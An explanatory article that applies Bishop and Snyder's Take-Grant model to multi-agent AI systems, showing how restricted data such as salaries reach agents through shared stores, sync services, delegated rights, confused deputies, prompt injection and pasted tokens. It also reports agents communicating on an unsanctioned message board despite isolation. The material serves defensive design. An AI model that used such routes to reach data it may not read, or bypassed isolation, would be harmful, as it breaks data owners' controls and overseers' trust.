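# How restricted data reach AI agents indirectly, through copies, shared stores and other agents

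## What does it mean for an agent to know data it has no right to read?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, calling tools and sending messages. An organisation that runs several agents will usually want to keep some of them away from some of its data. For example, the agent that schedules meetings should not see the payroll. The usual method is access control, a set of rules about which user or program may open which file. These rules don't control where a file's contents go after it is opened, and an agent that cannot open the file may still get the contents from a copy in a shared folder, from another agent's message, or by working them out from other things it has read. Computer scientists were writing about this gap in the 1970s, and much of their work also applies to AI agents.

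*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) gives a simple example. Two users, Baker and Charlie, can both read and write a shared mailbox file. Charlie may read File 3, but Baker may not. Baker asks Charlie to copy File 3 into the mailbox, Charlie does so, and Baker reads it there.

Baker and Charlie could also be AI agents. In this version, Charlie prepares a company's payroll, Baker schedules meetings, File 3 is the list of salaries, and the mailbox is a project folder that both agents use to hand over work. Charlie puts the list in the folder and Baker opens it. The software that checks requests has no reason to refuse any of these steps, because Charlie has the right to read File 3 and write to the folder, and Baker has the right to read the folder. Baker still gets the salaries, which the ban on File 3 was presumably meant to prevent.

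### Agents, tools and rights

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the American standards institute, describes an agent system as consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. A tool is a function that the model can call on, for instance to read a file, search a database or send a message. The model requests a tool by producing text, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. The context is everything the model has available when it produces its next output, or, in the words of Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), the set of tokens (short pieces of text) "included when sampling" from the model. So an agent has read File 3 once the contents of File 3 are in its context, however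 they got there. It can use a salary list from the folder just as well as the same list from the original file.

A right is permission for a subject to do one kind of thing, such as read or write, to a subject or object. A subject is an active party, such as a user or a running program, and an object is a passive thing, such as a file. Bishop and Snyder concede that "active" and "passive" are vague, and they let whoever models a system decide which parts are subjects and which are objects. AI agents are clearly subjects, because they act.

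A system can record rights in two main ways, which Rutgers University's course glossary, *Protection and the Operating System*, distinguishes by where the rights are stored. An access control list is stored with the object and shows who may do what to it, so the list on File 3 would include Charlie but not Baker. A capability is a token that names an object and gives its holder rights over it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compare it to an unforgeable ticket. Charlie would hold a ticket for File 3, but Baker would not. Neither scheme solves the mailbox problem, because the system checks the request to open File 3, and the folder is a different object with its own list or tickets. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary separately defines the harder task, "confinement", as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it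 cannot release the information.

In the 1979 version, Charlie put salaries in a shared folder because Baker asked. An agent might also do this because the task seemed to call for it, or because sharing all of its working files was the easiest way to hand over the work. Someone might also trick the agent, for example through prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent will read as data, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the attack works because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

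The mailbox case needs no attacker, although most writing about agent security focuses on prompt injection. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a paper from the company Kamiwaza AI, Tallam (2026) argues that even a perfect defence against prompt injection would leave open whether permissions still hold as agents delegate tasks and combine each other's results. That seems right, at least for Baker and Charlie, since Charlie can hand over the salaries without having read any hostile text.

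### May it, can it, has it

Someone who asks whether Baker "has access" to the salaries could be asking at least three things: whether Baker is allowed to read File 3, whether the file's contents can reach Baker, or whether they already have.

Baker has no right to read File 3, either before or after Charlie uses the folder. The administrator can confirm this by checking the list or the tickets.

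Whether the contents can reach Baker depends not only on Baker's own rights but also on whether there is a path and someone who will use it. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) describe the same situation with a system file that Alice may read and Bob may not. Bob can read it indirectly for as long as Alice sends him copies of the text. They point out that nobody can in general predict whether Bob will one day gain permission to open the file, since that depends on how everyone behaves, but a cautious analysis of the present rights can still give either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The same kind of analysis can be applied to whether Bob can learn the file's text. A "no" is much more useful than a "maybe" because it holds whatever the parties decide to do within the rules. Bishop and Snyder wrote four transfer rules for telling the two answers apart.

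Whether the contents have reached Baker depends on what has happened. The path through the folder may have been open for a year without Charlie ever putting a salary in it.

Bishop and Snyder also named two ways a subject can obtain information that it initially had no direct right to. In a de jure ("by right") transfer, the subject obtains the right to read the source itself. In their example, a third user, Abel, has a right to take rights that Baker holds. Abel takes Baker's right to read File 2 and then opens the file. In a de facto ("in fact") transfer, Bishop and Snyder write, the subject obtains the information, usually as a copy and with the help of others, without necessarily being able to get the right to read the source. Baker obtains information from File 3 this way. It never gains the right to read File 3 and instead reads a copy, which may be incomplete and will not reflect later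 changes to the original.

They chose the Latin terms to avoid the pejorative sound of "unauthorized", which is sensible because Charlie may have had a good reason to tell Baker. "De facto transfer" describes how information moved. Whether the transfer was a breach depends on whether the policy covers who may have the information as well as who may open the file.

The two kinds of transfer can also combine, which is a concern for anyone who runs agents on shared folders. Suppose that Abel takes from Baker the right to read the mailbox. Charlie then writes File 3 into the mailbox, perhaps believing that only Baker will read it, and Abel reads it too. An administrator who adds a new agent to an old project folder can cause much the same result without anyone doing anything unusual.

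(A warning about the word "authority", which changes its meaning from author to author. Bishop and Snyder use it for the right itself, so that Baker gets the information without the authority. Miller and Shapiro use it for everything a program can bring about, directly or through others, so that Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. "Right" is the safer word.)

What an agent may do also has to be considered again at every handover. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review the draft, and sends the result to a recipient outside the organisation. The assistant needs one permission to read the records, another to disclose them to any outside service that processes them, and a third to show the draft to the reviewing agent. The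 final delivery has its own conditions on content and recipient. "A valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next", Zhou and Zhang write. In the mailbox case, Charlie had permission to read the salaries and permission to use the folder, but no one had asked whether these amounted to permission to show salaries to Baker.

In Zhou and Zhang's second example, the gap is harder to spot. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. But when the system issues the agent's credential for the mail service, it includes only a general permission to send mail and omits the restriction to that summary and recipient. The mail service correctly finds the credential valid and has no way to stop the agent from sending a message to Bob.

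Li, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that the core problem for agents is governing the flow of information, of which permission is only a part. Their position paper tests nothing, but the mailbox case makes their view hard to dispute. Rules that govern flow usually work by attaching labels to data.

### When does an agent know something?

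"Know" is an awkward word to use for a program. Bishop and Snyder aptly called their formal test "can know", because it is true if some series of moves would let one party read what another holds, even if no one has made those moves. A true result therefore doesn't show that the data have arrived, which has to be established another way.

A workable definition is that an agent knows restricted data if the data are in its context, or if it can retrieve or reliably derive them without further help. This definition doesn't depend on whether a language model understands or believes anything, which is useful because a rule protecting salary data has to work either way. Some of the definition's implications do seem strange at first.

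After Charlie has put the list in the folder but before Baker has opened it, Baker's context contains nothing about salaries, but by the definition Baker knows them. People don't usually use "know" this way, since having a book on the shelf doesn't mean knowing what is in it, but there are two reasons to accept the definition for agents. First, an agent may keep much of what it has learned in notes outside its context, and if looking things up didn't count, it would know almost nothing of its own past work. Second, for the person who wants to keep the salaries from Baker, most of the damage is done once the list is in the folder, because Baker can read it at any time with a tool call. The drawback is that an agent with access to a large shared drive counts as knowing everything on it, including files it has never read. To find out whether the agent read something, one has to check what entered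 its context.

An hour earlier, before Charlie wrote anything, Baker did not know the salaries, because it still needed Charlie to get them. The distinction is less clear if Charlie is an agent that answers whatever Baker asks, because asking Charlie is then not obviously different from opening a folder. Whether it is different depends on how dependably Charlie answers, which has to be measured rather than settled by definition.

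An agent that merely guesses restricted data correctly does not know it. Suppose that File 3 holds a four-digit door code, 4071, and Baker says 4071. If Baker picked the number at random, it had one chance in 10,000 of being right, and it did not know the code. Whether Baker's answer depends on the file can be tested by running the whole episode again with a different code in the file and seeing whether the answer changes to match. One right answer is weaker evidence of knowledge when there are fewer possibilities, because a coin toss gets a yes-or-no secret right half of the time. But guessing becomes deriving once an agent can check its guesses. With unlimited tries at the lock, Baker will find the code in at most 10,000 tries, without needing the right to read File 3. Miller and Shapiro describe access to data in general as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". If a program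 can work out which number it wants, whether that is 3 or somebody's private key, it has the number.

An agent may also have a fact in its context that it never uses. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, give the example of an agent that checks a calendar through a web browser and receives the entire page, including other entries and personal details. If the agent correctly reports the meeting at three and never mentions the medical appointment at four, then by the definition it still knows about the appointment. Presence in the context overstates what the agent could tell anyone, because a model may overlook a detail in a long context and fail to produce it even when asked. It still seems the better place to draw the line, because the user's next question, or an instruction planted in the next email, may lead the agent to reveal the appointment. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend that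 tests of agents examine both what the agent did and which unauthorised effects remained possible.

Zhou and Zhang note that revoking a right can block future reads but cannot take back information that a recipient already has. If the administrator removes Charlie's access to File 3 tomorrow, neither agent will have the right to read the salaries, but both will still know them unless someone also clears the agents' contexts and the folder.

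Restricted data can reach an agent in three forms. A copy repeats the source's words or figures, in whole or in part. A summary restates part of the source in other words. An inference is something the agent works out for itself from data it had the right to read. For example, Baker subtracts last month's total wage bill from this month's and gets the pay of the one person who joined.

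## How do access rights show whether data can reach an agent?

Whether the salaries can reach Baker depends on several parties' rights at once, but ordinary access checks consider one request at a time. Tallam criticizes attribute-based access control for this. It decides each request from facts about the user, the file and the circumstances, and does not model the chain of accesses in a job shared among agents. Charlie's permission to write to the folder contains no reference to Baker, so someone has to examine everyone's rights together to find the connection.

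Bishop and Snyder started from the Take-Grant model, a 1970s theory that represents a system's rights as a diagram and gives the conditions under which a user can obtain a particular right. The model covers only de jure transfers, so they kept the diagram and added rules for de facto transfers, such as Baker's.

### Protection graphs

The diagram is a protection graph. It has a point for each subject and each object, and arrows, or edges, for the rights between them. An edge starts at the holder of the right and ends at whatever the right applies to, with the label r for read or w for write. (The model has two more rights, take and grant, with which subjects pass rights to one another. Here everyone's rights stay fixed.)

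An r edge from Charlie to File 3 means that Charlie may read File 3. Data move in the direction of a write edge but in the opposite direction to a read edge, so when Charlie reads the file, the salaries move from the file to Charlie.

Bishop and Snyder call these edges explicit because they stand for rights that the system has on record. They also draw dashed edges, which they call implicit. An implicit edge is always labeled r, and one from x to z means that what z holds could reach x, even if x has no right to read z. Analysts add implicit edges to record these possible flows. The software that checks requests doesn't use them, so an implicit edge from Baker to File 3 doesn't allow Baker to open the file.

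Edges can also run between two agents, since agents commonly read each other's output. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models a workflow as a graph in which an edge joins two agents when one can read what the other produces.

### The four de facto rules

Each rule takes two edges that meet at a middle point y and adds an implicit r edge from x to z, where x, y and z are all different. The starting edges can be explicit or implicit, so an analyst can apply one rule to an edge that another rule added.

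| Rule | Edges needed | Who must be a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Post | x reads y, z writes y | x and z |
| Pass | y writes x, y reads z | y |
| Spy | x reads y, y reads z | x and y |
| Find | y writes x, z writes y | y and z |

Post works like a mailbox. One agent, z, leaves data in y, and another agent, x, picks them up. For AI agents, y might be a project folder, a ticket queue or a table in a database.

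In the pass rule, only y acts, and both x and z can be files. If an agent compiles a weekly report from the payroll database, for example, the rule adds an implicit edge from the report to the database, which means that payroll data may now be in the report.

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, a later report that restates the rules, illustrates the spy rule with an example from an office. Alice is reading a confidential document at her desk, and Cathy, who sits behind her, reads it over her shoulder. A supervising agent that checks another agent's work by reading the full transcript is in Cathy's position, because the transcript includes whatever files the other agent opened.

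In the find rule, z sends data to y, and y forwards it to x, which only receives it. For example, one agent messages a second agent, which files the message in a project log. The log then has an implicit read edge to the first agent.

There are four rules because each of the two edges can be a read or a write. The subjects in the table are the parties that use a right, since a file can't read or write anything.

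### Testing for a path

Bishop and Snyder then define exactly what it means for a transfer to be possible. For two different points p and q in a protection graph G, the predicate can·know·f(p, q, G) is true if some sequence of the four rules leads to a graph with an r edge from p to q. The sequence may be empty, so the predicate is also true if p had the right to read q from the start. (A companion predicate, can·know, lets the parties change their rights along the way.)

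Trying the rules in every possible order would be tedious, but Theorem 3.1 makes this unnecessary. The predicate can·know·f(p, q, G) is true if and only if the original graph has an r edge from p to q or an admissible rw-path between them.

An rw-path is a chain of different points v₀, v₁, …, vₖ, where v₀ is p and vₖ is q. It has at least two links, and each link is a read or write edge, in either direction, between neighbouring points. The path is admissible if every link meets two conditions:

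1. The link carries data towards p. Either vᵢ₋₁ has a read edge to vᵢ, or vᵢ has a write edge to vᵢ₋₁.
2. The party that uses the right is a subject. This is vᵢ₋₁ if the link is a read and vᵢ if it is a write.

The condition on direction rules out some paths that look on a diagram as if they could carry data. If two agents can write to a folder but neither can read it, there is an rw-path between them, but neither can learn anything from the other through it.

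Two objects in a row block a transfer because of the condition on subjects. If vᵢ₋₁ and vᵢ are both files, data could move directly between them only if vᵢ₋₁ could read or vᵢ could write, and files do neither. Bishop and Snyder call such a pair a "barrier". A single object between two subjects does not block a transfer, because one subject can write to it and the other can read it.

The proof works by induction in both directions. Suppose there is an admissible path from p to q. If it has two links, it matches one of the four rules, and that rule adds the edge from p to q. If it is longer, the induction hypothesis applies to the path without its last link, so the rules can already add an r edge from p to vₖ₋₁, the last point before q. If vₖ₋₁ reads q, spy then adds the edge from p to q, and if q writes vₖ₋₁, post adds it.

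Both of these rules need p to be a subject, which the printed proof assumes without justification. If p is a file, the path must begin with a write by v₁, so one can complete the proof by first deriving an edge from v₁ to q and then applying pass.

For the other direction, suppose the rules have produced an implicit edge from p to q. Each implicit edge comes from two other edges, so we can keep replacing implicit edges with the pairs they came from until only a chain of explicit edges between p and q remains. This chain meets both conditions for an admissible path because each rule requires the right directions and subjects.

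The theorem also makes the test fast. A breadth-first search starts at p, collects every point one allowed link away, then every point one link away from those, and stops when it finds q or runs out of new points. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, so an organisation with thousands of agents and files could repeat the test every time somebody's rights change.

The 1979 definition has an odd consequence for agents that message each other. Suppose Charlie can write directly to Baker and there are no other edges between them. A path of one link is too short to count, so can·know·f is false for Baker and Charlie even though Charlie can tell Baker things. Under the same definition, the salaries can still reach Baker, because the pass rule connects Baker to File 3 through Charlie. Bishop's later definition fixes the problem by also counting a write edge from q to p,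 such as the one from Charlie to Baker.

### A worked example

Agent A may read a store S. Agent B may write to S and may read a file F. Nobody has given A any right to F, and the question is whether A can get its contents. The graph is:

`A --r--> S <--w-- B --r--> F`

Two rules settle it:

1. A reads S and B writes S. Both agents are subjects, so post adds an implicit r edge from A to B.
2. A now has an r edge to B, and B has one to F. Spy adds an implicit r edge from A to F.

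So can·know·f(A, F, G) is true. The theorem gives the same answer without applying any rules. On the path A, S, B, F, A reads S, B writes to S and B reads F. All three links carry data towards A, and both A and B are subjects.

The order in which the rules are applied matters, because some orders fail to derive a transfer that is possible. Suppose pass is applied first. B reads F and writes S, so pass adds an implicit edge from S to F. A can read S, and S may contain what was in F, but the rule for joining two reads is spy, which needs the middle point to be a subject, and S is a store. This order therefore doesn't show that A can reach F. Bishop and Snyder discuss a similar case and admit that the restriction can look too strict. They keep it because it guarantees that there is a subject to act wherever the transfer needs one. The theorem shows that the restriction does no harm, since another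 order of the rules succeeds whenever an admissible path exists.

An administrator can break this path by removing A's right to read S, B's right to write to S or B's right to read F, since the path needs all three. Taking away B's access to F may be impossible if B's job is payroll. Giving B a different place to write is often easier.

### A missing synchronisation service

Suppose the administrator does this. B now writes to a new store, S2, while A still reads S:

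`A --r--> S`

`S2 <--w-- B --r--> F`

The pass rule still adds an edge from S2 to F because B can copy the file into S2, but no rule applies after that. Nothing connects A's part of the graph to F's, so can·know·f(A, F, G) is false. On this evidence, the administrator can tell the payroll department that A will not get the salaries from B.

But the company also runs a synchronisation service, C, which somebody set up years ago so that staff in two offices would have the same files. Every night, it reads S2 and writes the contents to S. With C in the graph, the two parts join up:

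`A --r--> S <--w-- C --r--> S2 <--w-- B --r--> F`

The derivation now takes four steps:

1. Post adds an edge from A to C, because A reads S and C writes it.
2. Spy adds an edge from A to S2, because C reads S2.
3. Post adds an edge from A to B, because A has an edge to S2 and B writes S2.
4. Spy adds an edge from A to F, because B reads F.

A, B and F have not changed, and nobody has broken a rule or received a new right. The administrator's "no" followed correctly from the graph, but it was wrong about the company because the graph didn't fully represent it.

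Bishop calls a model "safe" if no sequence of allowed moves leads to the transfer, and a real system "secure" only if its model is safe and the system implements it correctly. The administrator's model was safe, but the real system did not implement it correctly, so the system was not secure.

Leaving a subject or an edge out of the graph can lead to a false "no" about whether data can reach an agent, which is unfortunate because people want to rely on that answer. The omission can't cause a false "yes", because adding the missing subject or edge could create a path but couldn't remove one.

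Anything that copies data without a person or an agent telling it to should be drawn on the graph as a subject, and that includes the synchronisation service C. People tend to think of such a service as something like a disk, and might well classify it as an object. The path would then contain three objects in a row, S, C and S2, and the test would wrongly report a barrier. Bishop and Snyder suggest that a program might count as passive if one knows that it doesn't disseminate information, but C's purpose is to disseminate it.

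Channels can also appear without anyone setting them up on purpose. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 1,200 AI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board before the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, despite measures meant to isolate them. A graph of the system as its operators intended it would presumably not have included the message board.

### Drawing the graph for real agents

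An analyst could try to avoid omissions by having software draw the graph. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this from agent programs' source code. If one agent writes to a state object, such as a shared session, and another agent reads it, AgentFlow draws a path from the writer through the object to the reader. This is the pattern of the post rule, with arrows that follow the data. The tool also draws edges for messages, task results and whatever one agent hands over when it transfers a job to another.

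On a sample of 60 real projects, AgentFlow completed the analysis of 59 and recovered 1,222 data-flow edges, while the two older tools recovered none. So the code often contains the information this kind of analysis needs, but until recently tools for agent programs didn't extract it. Wang and colleagues also ran AgentFlow on 5,399 programs, and in 238 of them it reported routes by which the text of a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, such as one that sends email.

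Like can·know·f, AgentFlow includes everything the program permits, because nobody can tell from source code what a language model will choose to do. But it covers only programs built with five frameworks. A synchronisation service that the IT department runs separately would not be in the source code, so C would probably be missing from AgentFlow's graph too.

Another approach starts from the organisation's list of permissions. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, connects agent U to agent V if U can write to a resource that V can read, or if the two can message each other. Parisel treats every message channel as running both ways, since an agent that only delegates tasks still receives the results. This precaution is sensible and easy to forget when drawing a graph by hand. Parisel also repeats the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change.

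However, Parisel keeps a connection only if it reaches a threshold on a risk score based on how sensitive the agents' resources are and how far apart they are in the organisation. In the paper's worked example, one agent writes its decisions to a queue that another agent reads. The connection scores about 0.014 against a threshold of about 0.219, so the graph omits it. This may be reasonable for deciding which connections to review first, but it hides a path that data can take, just as forgetting the synchronisation service would. Parisel says the score is "not evidence of direct data flow", and a connection missing from the graph could still carry data.

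The labels on the edges also matter. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a permission graph with only one kind of edge, which means that one party may "access or influence" another. For example, a user has an edge to their own calendar but not to somebody else's. This is enough to check whether a user may use a calendar. But an analyst looking for admissible paths in such a graph would have to assume that data can travel both ways along every edge, and would get many more false alarms than with separate labels for reading and writing.

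### What the test leaves open

A path that the test finds may never be used, but Bishop's model treats every possible transfer as having taken place. Bishop and Snyder also assume that all parties cooperate perfectly, which they concede may be prudent but not very realistic.

The assumption fits some parties much better than others. C copies everything in S2 every night, so once B has written the salaries there, they will almost certainly reach S. Whether B writes them there depends on its instructions and on how the language model interprets those instructions. The graph doesn't show this difference, because it has the same kind of edge for B and C. *Extending the Take-Grant Protection Model*, a later paper, adds costs to the model so that an analyst can compare routes, and warns that the route that looks best on the diagram may be wrong in some contexts.

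A path also does not guarantee a complete or current copy. Language-model agents tend to restate what they read in their own words when they pass it on. In the workflows that *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* describes, each agent forwards its answer without the material behind it, so evidence from an early agent is rewritten at every step before it reaches a late one. An implicit edge from A to F could therefore represent the complete salary list or one garbled sentence about it.

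This gives the payroll department a reason to treat the test as a cautious warning. It is a bigger problem for someone who needs the path to work, for example so that a reviewing agent receives a report of an error another agent found.

A negative result also has limits, even if the graph is complete. The rules follow data from one reader or writer to the next, so they don't cover what A could infer from other data that it is allowed to read. Bishop and Snyder call the four rules "a representative sample" and expect some systems to allow transfers that the rules don't capture. Suppose that A can list the names of the files in S2 but can't open them. If B saves a file there as "redundancies_June", A can learn something from the name without an r edge to S2. An analyst can cover this case by drawing the list of file names as a separate object that B writes and A reads, but only after noticing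 that file names can carry data.

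## What changes when agents can pass on rights or refuse to cooperate?

The tests so far assume that everyone's rights stay fixed and that everyone cooperates. Working agents often fit neither assumption. A coordinating agent that starts a sub-agent usually gives it access to some files or services. An agent may also refuse a request, or carry it out without understanding what it is for. Bishop and Snyder deal with changing rights by restoring take and grant, the two rights left out of the protection graph above, and later papers deal with refusal.

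### Four rules for changing rights

The four de jure rules change the explicit edges of the graph. The party that acts, x, is always a subject.

- Take: if x has a take right over y, x can copy any right that y holds.
- Grant: if x has a grant right over y, x can give y a copy of any right that x holds.
- Create: x can make a new subject or object and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights that it holds over y.

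Abel used the take rule to get Baker's right to read File 2. Baker kept the right and didn't have to act, which matters when agents can refuse to cooperate.

The predicate can·share(α, p, q, G) is true if some sequence of these rules gives p the right α over q. Take and grant edges look as if they work in one direction only, but two cooperating subjects can use them in both. Suppose Abel may take rights from Baker, and Baker wants Abel's right to read File 1:

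1. Baker creates an object v, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Abel takes Baker's grant right over v.
3. Abel grants v the right to read File 1.
4. Baker takes that right from v.

Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* defines an island as a largest possible group of subjects joined by take or grant edges. Every member of an island can get any right that another member holds. A coordinator that can take its sub-agents' rights can therefore also pass its own rights to them, even if nobody gave it a grant right.

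Rights can also cross from one island to another over a bridge, a path of take and grant edges that may run through objects. Not every path of these edges can transfer rights. For example, if two agents can both take from an object but neither can grant to it, neither can put a right there for the other to take.

Unless p already has the right, the theorem for can·share then requires four conditions: some s must hold the right, some subject must be s or be able to take from s, some subject must be p or be able to grant to p, and a chain of islands and bridges must join those two subjects. As with the earlier test, checking this takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

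### When neither kind of rule is enough

Bishop and Snyder give a graph in which p can learn q only by combining the two kinds of rule:

`p <--g-- x --r--> y <--w-- z --t--> s --r--> q`

Here g stands for grant and t for take. In this example, q is the salary file, s is the payroll agent and p is the scheduling agent. A coordinator, x, can grant rights to p, and a support agent, z, can take rights from s. The support agent writes to a task board, y, which the coordinator reads.

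The de jure rules can't give p the right to read q. Only s has that right, and no take or grant edges connect the coordinator's side of the graph to the support agent's. The de facto rules can't give p a way to read q either, because p starts with no read or write edges.

One way to combine them is to pass on existing rights. The coordinator grants p the right to read the task board, and the support agent takes from s the right to read the salary file. The graph now contains this path:

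`p --r--> y <--w-- z --r--> q`

This path has the same shape as the one from agent A through store S and agent B to file F, so post and spy apply as before. The support agent reads the salaries and writes them on the board, where the scheduling agent reads them.

The other way is to create new shared objects. The coordinator creates a file m and grants p the right to read it. The payroll agent creates a file n, and the support agent takes from it the right to read n. This gives a longer path:

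`p --r--> m <--w-- x --r--> y <--w-- z --r--> n <--w-- s --r--> q`

The payroll agent copies the salaries into n, the support agent copies them to the board, and the coordinator copies them into m for the scheduling agent to read.

These two routes would look different to an administrator. On the first, the support agent acquires a right to read the salary file, so it would appear in a list of that file's readers unless it used the remove rule afterwards. On the second, the only new rights are over two new files, not the salary file or the task board, so an alert on changes to the salary file's permissions would not go off.

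The predicate can·know(p, q, G) covers both routes. It is true if some sequence of de jure and de facto rules leads to a read edge, explicit or implicit, from p to q. Theorem 5.1 gives the exact condition. Either can·share is true for the read right, or there is a chain of subjects u₁, …, uₙ such that:

1. u₁ is p, or can write to p, if necessary after taking the right to do so.
2. uₙ is q, or can read q, if necessary after taking the right to do so.
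3. Each neighbouring pair in the chain is joined by a bridge or by a connection that carries data towards p.

A connection is a path between two subjects. After any necessary takes, either the nearer subject can read the farther one, or the farther one can write to the nearer one or to something the nearer one can read. In the example, the chain is p, x, z, s. Bridges join p to x and z to s, and the task board connects x to z.

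The proof relies on the de jure rules being unable to use implicit edges. An analyst can therefore put all the changes of rights before all the movements of data. The analyst then only has to check whether the parties can rearrange their rights so that an admissible path exists, which they can do exactly when the chain exists. This test is also fast.

A bridge carries data in both directions because the two subjects can always use it to set up a shared file. Under condition 3, a take or grant right between two agents is therefore also a channel for data, even if the designer added it only so that one agent could delegate work to the other.

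### An owner who refuses

All of this assumes that everyone cooperates. In *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Snyder (1980) asks what p can get if the owners of a right won't grant it. The predicate can·steal is true if p lacks the right at first and can obtain it without any original owner granting it to anyone. The main requirements are that someone can deliver the right to p and that p can get a take right over an owner.

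An owner that refuses to give a right may still take part in other ways, and Snyder remarks that it "could be duped into participating". In Snyder's example, the owner grants the thief a take right over a third party. This looks harmless, but the third party can take rights from the owner, so the thief can use the third party to get the right that the owner refused to give.

Bishop defines a matching predicate for information, can·snoop. It is true if x can steal the right to read y, or can get y's contents without help from anyone who could already read y. In Bishop's example of an office, Alice keeps a confidential document in a vault and locks the vault key in her desk. Bobby, the chief of building security, has a master key to the desks. He can copy the vault key and read the document whatever Alice does, so can·snoop is true for Bobby. Cathy can read the document only over Alice's shoulder,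 which requires Alice to read it where Cathy can see, so can·snoop is false for her.

Alice can stop Cathy by reading in the vault, but she can't stop Bobby, however careful she is. To stop him, someone has to take away the master key.

The payroll agent in the six-point graph has the same problem that Alice has with Bobby. By Bishop's theorem, p can snoop on q, because the support agent can take the read right from the payroll agent and then put the salaries on the board. This route doesn't need the payroll agent's help, although the route through new files does. Even if a developer trained the payroll agent to refuse every request for salaries, the salaries could still reach the scheduling agent.

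Suppose the developer replaces the support agent's take right with a grant right that runs the other way, from the payroll agent to the support agent:

`z <--g-- s`

The salaries can still reach the scheduling agent, but only if the payroll agent agrees to help. Its refusals now count for something.

In *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop turns this into a general requirement. For owners to be able to share rights and information without anyone being able to steal them, no subject may hold a take right or be the target of one. The create rule must also change so that a subject can't give itself a take right over a subject it creates. For agents, this means that an agent may give others access, but they may never take it from that agent. Checking each new right against this requirement takes constant time, however large the system is.

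Complete isolation requires much more. There must be no bridge or connection between any two subjects, and a subject may not keep a take, grant, read or write right over a subject it creates. Bishop calls this policy "so restrictive as to be uninteresting". It would rule out a coordinator that starts sub-agents and reads their results.

### How many agents does it take?

If a transfer needs several agents, a designer may hope that at least one will refuse. Snyder calculates the smallest number that must act to transfer a right. For each subject, Snyder lists the subject itself and everything it can take from or grant to, directly or after a series of takes. Snyder then draws a new graph, the conspiracy graph, with one point for each subject, and joins two points if their lists share an entry through which a right can pass, for instance when one subject can grant to it and the other can take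 from it.

The search then looks for the shortest path between a subject that can deliver the right to p and a subject that holds the right or can take it from a holder. The number of subjects on that path is exactly the number of conspirators needed. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, finds the number of conspirators needed to pass information and uses the result to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft on a network.

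In the payroll example, three agents have to cooperate, and the payroll agent isn't one of them. The coordinator has to grant a right, the support agent has to take one and copy the salaries, and the scheduling agent has to read the board.

Bishop and Snyder suggest that this number might indicate how likely a transfer is, since a large group of collaborators is harder to enlist than a small one. This reasoning seems much weaker for AI agents. Agents that run on the same language model with similar instructions may well all agree to the same request, so their refusals are far from independent.

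The minimum also doesn't identify which agent to restrict, because another route may avoid any particular agent on the shortest path. A more direct method is to remove each agent from the graph in turn and rerun the can·know test. Removing the coordinator disconnects the scheduling agent from the rest of the graph, and removing the support agent leaves no route out of payroll, so restricting either would block every route. Restricting what the payroll agent does won't help as long as the support agent can take its rights, even though the payroll agent seems the obvious choice because it handles the salaries.

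### Help given by mistake

In these theorems, an agent "cooperates" if it makes the necessary move, even if it misunderstood the request or someone tricked it. For example, Bishop's Alice cooperates with Cathy just by reading at her desk.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic case of a program that mistakenly helps a user exceed their rights. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing file. A user who had no right to change that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler could write there, regardless of who had chosen the file.

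Hardy's compiler damaged a file, but a deputy can also leak one. Suppose Baker, who may not read File 3, asks Charlie to proofread a document and gives File 3 as its name. Charlie opens the file with its own right and returns the corrected text, including the salaries. The log shows Charlie reading a file it is allowed to read.

Hardy's remedy was for the user to hand over a capability for the output file along with the request. The compiler would then write the output with the user's right and use its own right only for its statistics. Under the same rule, Baker would have to supply a ticket for File 3, and the request would fail because Baker doesn't have one.

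This works well for a compiler, which has no use for the billing file's contents, but less well for an agent that prepares the payroll. Charlie may already have the salaries in its context when Baker's request arrives, and can then answer without opening a file. No check on file access will stop that, whichever agent's ticket the system requires.

Prompt injection can produce this kind of help even if Baker asks for nothing. A false result from can·snoop shows that nobody can get the data without help from those who may read them, so a designer should be wary of relying on it unless those readers are hard to fool.

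### Tokens that can be read

The model's separate rules for rights and information are based on the assumption that ordinary programs can't read or copy capabilities the way they can a file's contents. In *The Sharing of Rights and Information*, Bishop describes a capability as "permissions encoded as information", so anyone who has a copy of it has the access it grants. Capability systems therefore normally keep capabilities where ordinary processes can't reach them.

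Many credentials that agents use today have no such protection. An access token is often a string of characters that a service accepts from anyone who presents it. Developers put tokens in configuration files, and agents can paste them into messages. If Charlie shares its whole working directory with Baker, and one of the files contains a token for the payroll database, Baker can use that token to open the database.

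Baker obtained the token as information, but the token gives it a right to read the source. In the 1979 terminology, a de facto transfer has become a de jure one. This is worse than getting a copy of the salary list, which goes out of date, because Baker can use the token to read next month's salaries too. If the token also allows writing, Baker can change them.

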